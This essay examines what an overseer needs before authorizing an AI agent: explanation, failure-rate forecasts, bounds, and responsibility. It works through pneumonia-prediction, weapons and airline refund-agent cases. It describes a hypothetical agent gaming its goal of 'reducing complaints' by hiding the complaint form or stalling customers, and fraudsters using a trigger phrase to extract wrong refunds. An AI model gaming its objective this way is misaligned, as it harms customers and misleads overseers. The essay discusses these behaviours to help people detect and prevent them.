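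1. An overseer may authorize a system only if she has good reason to expect acceptable behavior in use.
2. Use will include conditions that the tests did not.
3. A system that was right for the wrong reasons may fail in those conditions.
4. Only an explanation can show whether its reasons were right.
5. So she needs an explanation before she authorizes it.

Rich Caruana and colleagues describe a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It rated patients with asthma as lower risk than average, which matched the hospital records, because doctors had sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where they did well. A hospital that used the scores to decide whom to send home would have denied these patients the care that made their scores accurate. More tests on the same records would not have revealed the danger, because the asthmatic patients in them had received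 that care.

Minor, Moyes and Sohrabi (2021), in *Predictability & understanding technology*, give the example of a weapon trained to recognize tanks when nobody knows which features it has learned to look for. Its user can only say that it will attack things that look like tanks in some way she can't describe. Minor and colleagues want users to be able to state, before use, which external conditions will trigger force, and they would not accept a weapon that changes those conditions after launch. Article 36's *'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability* argues for making explicability a legal requirement, which would prohibit some kinds of system.

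This requirement is less demanding than it sounds. Minor and colleagues don't expect users to read code, and they point out that they were able to talk to each other online without understanding the software they used. Knowing what triggers a weapon is explanatory knowledge, but testers can gain it by experiment, without looking inside the system.

### Medicines that nobody could explain

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 against requiring explanations from medical AI. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and researchers still can't explain why lithium stabilizes mood. London argues that if evidence that a drug works is enough for a doctor to prescribe it, evidence that a system is accurate should be enough for a doctor to use it. He adds that preferring less accurate systems because they are easier to explain harms patients by leaving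 diseases undiagnosed. Chan (2023), in *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, advises doctors to avoid straightforward uses of opaque systems but treats London's argument as the best objection to that advice.

Medical history also gives reason to distrust explanations. Surgeons long favored radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return. The theory was plausible, but clinical trials showed it was false. A surgeon who knew the trial results, even without a theory to explain them, knew more about what would help her patients than one who relied on the theory alone.

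Two differences weaken the comparison between an AI agent and a pill. Lithium is the same substance every year, while a supplier may replace an agent's model twice in six months. People can also try to trick an agent through the messages it reads, which isn't possible with a drug. London would also limit each medical system to the tasks it has been tested on, so his position depends on restricting what the system does as well as predicting how it will perform.

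The pneumonia case shows that Boothby's worry is partly right, but that the argument goes too far. Testing the intended use by sending low-scoring patients home would have exposed the problem without any explanation, but it might have killed some of them. A doctor who saw that asthma lowered the score would have recognized the mistake immediately. Explanation is therefore especially valuable before authorization when the right test would be dangerous, though it is not the only way to discover wrong reasons.

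Some defenders of explanation are more concerned with the person affected by a decision. *"Just" accuracy?* argues that procedural fairness demands explainability when AI helps allocate medical resources. Such an argument could hold even if explanations never prevented an error. It also applies to a passenger whose refund the airline's agent refuses, but she needs the reasons only when she is refused. Before granting the permission, the manager needs to know only that someone will be able to give her those reasons.

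In a review of the medical debate, Blackman finds a compelling case against opaque systems that act autonomously, but not against every medical AI system that lacks an explanation.

### Handlers and designers

*Explainable AI in the military domain* (Wood, 2024) argues that explanations mainly help the people who design and repair a system, while a soldier who deploys it needs to know when it will work and when it won't. Wood compares an opaque weapon to a combat dog, whose mind nobody can read. The dog's handler can still predict its behavior better than an animal psychologist could, because the handler has trained with it. Wood says he can distinguish six kinds of sniffing in his dog and doubts that a written description would enable a stranger to do the same.

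Wood also warns that explainability could become a "check box" that makes a dangerous deployment look acceptable. In 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. In Wood's view, making the ship's combat system explainable would not have addressed the problem, which was how the crew, the system and other units worked together.

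An airline's refund manager, though, knows her agent less well than a handler knows a dog. The handler works closely with one animal, while the manager sees few of the 100,000 requests her agent gets each month. The supplier can also replace the agent's model overnight, and her experience with the old model may be of little use with the new one. Wood's argument is strongest for a system that seldom changes and whose handler has watched it in many situations.

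### What accuracy leaves out

Buijsman (2026) argues in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* that accuracy is insufficient even if only outcomes matter, because people usually make the final decision using the system's output. In one experiment he describes, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They were right 55.5 percent of the time on their own and 53.9 percent with help from a system that was 86 percent accurate, mostly because they kept their own answers when the system's answers differed. In another, 181 recruiters assessed job candidates. Those using an 85 percent accurate system put in less effort and did worse than those using a 75 percent accurate one.

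Explanations do not reliably help overseers. Buijsman reports that the usual kinds have made little or no difference in most experiments, though some designed for a particular task have helped. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) cites a study in which radiologists identified lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately when the system highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had influenced it. It also cites a study in which explanation tools produced reassuring accounts of untrained models. If regulators required an explanation before every authorization, suppliers could often comply by providing explanations that didn't help anyone.

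Buijsman proposes arranging the work so that a person can explain the important decisions without having to explain the AI system. He describes a health insurer whose system pays claims that score highly enough. An employee evaluates all the others without AI assistance, so a person makes every rejection and can give the reasons for it.

The airline could do the same by letting its agent pay refunds but not refuse them. If the agent passed 10,000 of its 100,000 monthly requests to staff, reviewing them at two minutes each would take about 330 hours, the work of two full-time employees. A person would then make every decision to refuse a refund. This arrangement doesn't protect the airline from the agent's wrong payments, so the manager still needs a forecast or a limit for those.

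### Whether prediction is enough

According to Buijsman, the philosophers Durán and Jongsma hold that a reliable process justifies people in believing its results even if it is opaque. They count expert knowledge as part of reliability, as well as test scores. For example, a system that rated criminality from faces would fail their standard however well it did in tests, because experts know that faces don't indicate criminality. Applied to authorization, the argument becomes:

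1. An overseer may authorize a system if its expected benefits exceed its expected harms.
2. A reliable forecast of how often it fails, and at what cost, tells her the expected harms.
3. So a reliable forecast is enough.

Suppose each action saves *v* dollars and each failure loses *L* dollars. The permission pays for itself if the failure rate *p* satisfies *pL* < *v*, so *p* must be below *v*/*L*. Since *n* trials without a failure put a ceiling of about 3/*n* on the rate, showing this with 95 percent confidence takes about

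*n* = 3*L*/*v*

clean trials. Breaking even is a reasonable test when the overseer risks her own money, but a low one when other people bear the harm.

Rare catastrophes require more trials than anyone can run. The refund agent saves about 1 dollar of staff time per request. If it could expose the airline's whole customer database, at a cost of 50 million dollars, the airline would need 150 million clean trials, or 125 years of requests. Even then, the average outcome would be a poor guide if one such loss could bankrupt the company.

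Adversaries undermine the average in another way. For ordinary customers, the failure rate is

*p* = Σ *P*(*c*) *p*(*c*),

where *P*(*c*) is how often context *c* occurs and *p*(*c*) is the chance that the agent fails in it. A fraudster chooses the context, so his success rate is closer to the largest *p*(*c*) he can find. Suppose one ordinary request in 10,000 contains a phrase that always produces a wrong payment. The forecast is then ten wrong payments a month. A fraudster who discovers the phrase and sends it 500 times will collect 100,000 dollars, although the forecast was accurate for honest customers.

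When many copies of a system share a weakness, their errors also tend to come together. Suppose a supplier's agent handles 5 million requests a month for 50 airlines and wrongly pays one in 10,000. The expected number of wrong payments is 500. If the errors are independent, the monthly count will typically vary by about 22. If any two errors have correlation *ρ*, the variance is

*Np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*],

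where *N* is the number of requests. A correlation of only 0.001 raises the typical variation from 22 to about 1,600. Since the count can't fall below zero, this means many quiet months and a few terrible ones. Human clerks share some weaknesses too, but a trick that fools one may not fool the next. Boothby adds that people can usually identify and understand a human error, whereas they may not find out in time, or ever, what went wrong in an AI system.

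The last problem is that conditions in use can differ from those in testing. Wood accepts that nobody can know exactly what a drone will do while mapping unfamiliar tunnels, because nobody knows what it will find there. He thinks people should ask instead whether they can predict what it will do given various inputs. That standard works well if the tests covered similar inputs. Otherwise, people who forecast the drone's behavior have to assume that the new tunnels resemble those used in testing in whatever ways affect it.

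All four problems concern incomplete forecasts. An overseer who knew the full range of possible losses, including what adversaries would try and how errors would cluster, would need no further knowledge to decide whether the risk was worth taking, but no test discussed here provides such a forecast. An average failure rate is enough only when individual losses are small, errors are nearly independent, nobody gains much by causing them, and someone will notice quickly if conditions change.

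### Whether bounds are enough

An overseer who can't predict a system might try to limit it so tightly that prediction becomes unnecessary:

1. Her duty is to prevent unacceptable outcomes.
2. Bounds make those outcomes impossible.
3. So she may let the system do anything within the bounds.

The debate about weapons offers some support. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)* argues that using unpredictable weapons of this kind may still be morally acceptable under restricted conditions. *Reliability standards for autonomous weapons* similarly argues that unreliability should affect how, when and where armed forces use these weapons, but does not support one conclusion about them all. Wood gives the example of AI pilots trained for dogfights. Their decisions are almost certainly opaque, but a dogfight offers few chances to attack the wrong target.

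Bounds are enough when the worst outcome they allow is acceptable. Suppose the airline gives its agent 500 goodwill vouchers worth 10 dollars each, and nothing else. The airline can lose at most 5,000 dollars, which it had planned to give away anyway, so the manager doesn't need a forecast to protect its budget.

Even here, the agent could give every voucher to customers who write in English. A spending limit doesn't make the spending fair, and it doesn't limit refusals. The refund agent could refuse every request without approaching its daily cap of 100,000 dollars, and customers would go without about 2.4 million dollars a month in proper refunds. The manager could detect either problem by comparing outcomes between groups and checking a sample of refusals. Buijsman credits Maya Krishnan with the point that such comparisons can reveal bias without an explanation of the system.

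The list of unacceptable outcomes may also be incomplete. Boothby says testers must have a complete list of the factors that can make a system perform badly. His own list includes bias, deception, hacking and corrupted software, but ends with "any other cause", which shows how hard it is to make such a list complete. An overseer who lists unacceptable outcomes has the same difficulty.

Statisticians have a way to estimate how much such a list is missing. Under the Good–Turing rule, the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is about

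(kinds seen exactly once) / (all incidents seen).

If an airline has recorded 40 incidents, 8 of them the only one of their kind, the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is about 8/40, or 20 percent. This estimate assumes that incidents keep coming from the same source, so it doesn't account for a new tool or a new type of fraud.

The manager can permit only actions on an approved list instead of listing forbidden ones. This is safer, but approved actions can still cause harm. If a husband shares his wife's inbox, even a standard email confirming a refund could reveal a trip she had kept secret from him.

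Tighter bounds also make the agent less useful, since a low cap delays legitimate refunds after a storm. The manager has to forecast what her customers will need to choose a sensible cap, even if she makes no forecast about the agent.

### Answering for what nobody predicted

In 2004 Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines would leave some harms with nobody to answer for them. His reasoning was:

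1. A person is responsible for a machine's action only if she has enough control over it.
2. Control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives.
3. With a machine that learns as it operates, nobody has enough knowledge or control.
4. So it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible for what it does.

One of Matthias's examples is an elevator that learns from a building's traffic. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the elevator had changed its own program since leaving the factory. Matthias thought society would have to either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face a "responsibility gap".

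He did not think statistics would close the gap, because knowing that 97 percent of elevators run close to their best performance doesn't establish who is responsible for the one that failed. But in a footnote he conceded that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such elevators without adequately advertising their dangers. He called this "a different point", but it is the more important one for an overseer.

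The refund manager could not have predicted that her agent would accept a particular forged certificate in March. She could have found out that it sometimes accepts forgeries, roughly how often, and how much money it could pay out. She chose to let it pay claims anyway, and it is fair to hold her responsible for that choice. The agent's failure rate is good evidence about whether the permission was reasonable, though it may not settle who is to blame for one wrong payment. If she didn't know the rate and set no limit, she can be held responsible for deploying the agent anyway.

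Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), defends a view close to that of Baum and colleagues, that people can be answerable without fault or foresight. He holds that a person is answerable for a harm if she caused it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind. He uses Bernard Williams's example of a careful lorry driver who, through bad luck, runs over a child. The driver is not to blame, but it would be callous of him to say that the death had nothing to do with him. He owes the family an account of what happened, even if he can only say that he did his best and failed.

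Kiener concludes that AI creates too many answerable people, not too few. In one of his cases, a self-driving car speeds up because its software misclassifies a gap in the fog as clear weather, then skids because its owner has fitted tires with less grip. Neither the software error nor the tires alone would have caused the crash. The engineer and the owner are both answerable for the whole accident, because a second contributor doesn't excuse the first.

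This is only a partial reply to Matthias, who was also concerned with legal liability. A person can satisfy Kiener's requirement by explaining herself and perhaps apologizing, but that doesn't compensate anyone who was injured. A bureaucracy can also make the wrong person "carry the can", as Minor and colleagues put it. In Boothby's account of military practice, commanders may assume that the weapons their state issues are lawful within the limits set by its review, so the state bears much of the responsibility for choosing those weapons. Matthias told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple.

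### Three mandates for one agent

The calculations and table below are original analysis applying the arguments to the airline. They do not summarize any law or published standard.

**Small, reversible refunds.** The agent may pay up to 200 dollars per request, and the payment system holds each refund for two days. Each request saves 1 dollar of staff time, and a wrong payment loses 200 dollars. The manager therefore needs to show that the agent wrongly pays fewer than one request in 200, which takes

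3 × 200 / 1 = 600 clean trials.

She doesn't need that evidence before the agent starts work. In a trial, the agent can handle 600 real requests while a person checks every payment during the two-day hold. The checking takes 20 hours and costs 600 dollars. As long as the checker catches the mistakes, the airline loses almost nothing even if the agent performs badly, so she can start the trial without a forecast and use the results to make one.

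After the trial, the manager can have someone check 100 random requests a day. Suppose fraudsters find a weakness and the agent begins to make 1,000 wrong payments a month, or 1 percent of requests. The chance that three days of checks will include at least one of them is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 percent,

assuming the checker recognizes a wrong payment when she sees it. The agent will have wrongly paid about 20,000 dollars by then. If the manager immediately suspends payments and staff find and cancel the wrong ones still on hold, the airline loses about 6,700 dollars. She can look for the cause afterward.

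**Large, irreversible transfers.** Now suppose the agent also settles accounts with travel companies, making 100 bank transfers a month that average 250,000 dollars each. Nobody can reverse them. An accountant would need an hour to check each one, at a cost of 60 dollars. To justify skipping that check, the airline would need

3 × 250,000 / 60 = 12,500 clean trials,

which is more than ten years of transfers. It could run simulated trials faster, but they would not show what a determined fraudster might invent.

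Bounds can't replace prediction here, because any bound that allows a proper transfer of 250,000 dollars also allows a wrong one. Restricting payments to verified accounts helps, since an established business partner is more likely than a thief to return a mistaken payment. The airline should still have a person approve each transfer, because that costs 6,000 dollars a month and 25 million dollars is at risk.

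An accountant deciding whether to approve a transfer proposed by an AI agent needs the contract, the invoice and the account number. An explanation of why the agent proposed the transfer would add little, since a correct proposal can have a strange cause. If the agent keeps proposing wrong transfers, an explanation would help the engineer who has to fix the agent.

**An open-ended mandate.** Finally, suppose the manager tells the agent to "reduce complaints about canceled flights" and lets it pay refunds, issue vouchers, email customers, book hotels and edit the airline's website. She can't calculate how many trials she needs, because she doesn't know all the ways the agent could fail or how much each failure would cost. She can cap its spending, but that wouldn't stop it from reducing complaints by moving the complaint form to a page that is hard to find.

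Explanation adds the most in this case. An engineer could run the agent in a copy of the website and vary whether its instructions measure success by the number of complaints or by whether customers received what they were owed. If the agent hides the complaint form only under the first instruction, she has learned that it is working to lower the count. She can then predict other ways it might do so, such as closing complaints early or making customers wait until they give up, even if these don't appear in past data. Each prediction suggests a new test or limit.

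Her explanation might still be wrong or incomplete. The agent's own account and current tools for reading its internal activity are weak guides to surprising behavior. The manager therefore can't get enough knowledge of any kind to justify the whole mandate. She should divide it into narrower permissions, such as paying small refunds and offering hotel rooms within a fixed budget, and have a person approve changes to the website.

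| Type of action | Prediction needed before | Bounds needed before | Explanation needed before | What can wait until after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, reversible refunds | Fewer than 1 wrong payment in 200, which a supervised trial can establish | Spending caps and a two-day hold | None | Checks of random samples, and the cause of any rise in errors |
| Refusals | How often the agent wrongly refuses, compared between groups of customers | A person makes the final decision to refuse | None, if someone will be able to give the reasons | Reasons for each refusal |
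| Emails with personal details | How often details reach strangers, including people who lie to get them | Approved templates, sent only to the address on the booking | None, unless a safe test is impossible | The cause of a disclosure, but not the limits that prevent one |
| Large, irreversible transfers | Known weaknesses in the agent's proposals | Verified accounts and a person's approval of each transfer | Evidence that the airline owes the money, but not the cause of the proposal | The cause of wrong proposals |
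| Open-ended mandate | Behavior in situations nobody has tested, which is rarely available | Limits on money, tools and time, which will miss some harms | What the agent responds to, which is rarely certain | Very little, so divide the mandate |

What an overseer needs to know to authorize an action can change even if the agent doesn't. If the bank stopped holding refunds for two days, a bad agent could lose up to 120,000 dollars during the 600-request trial. The manager would then need either to see the test results before the agent made its first payment or to have a person approve each payment during the trial.
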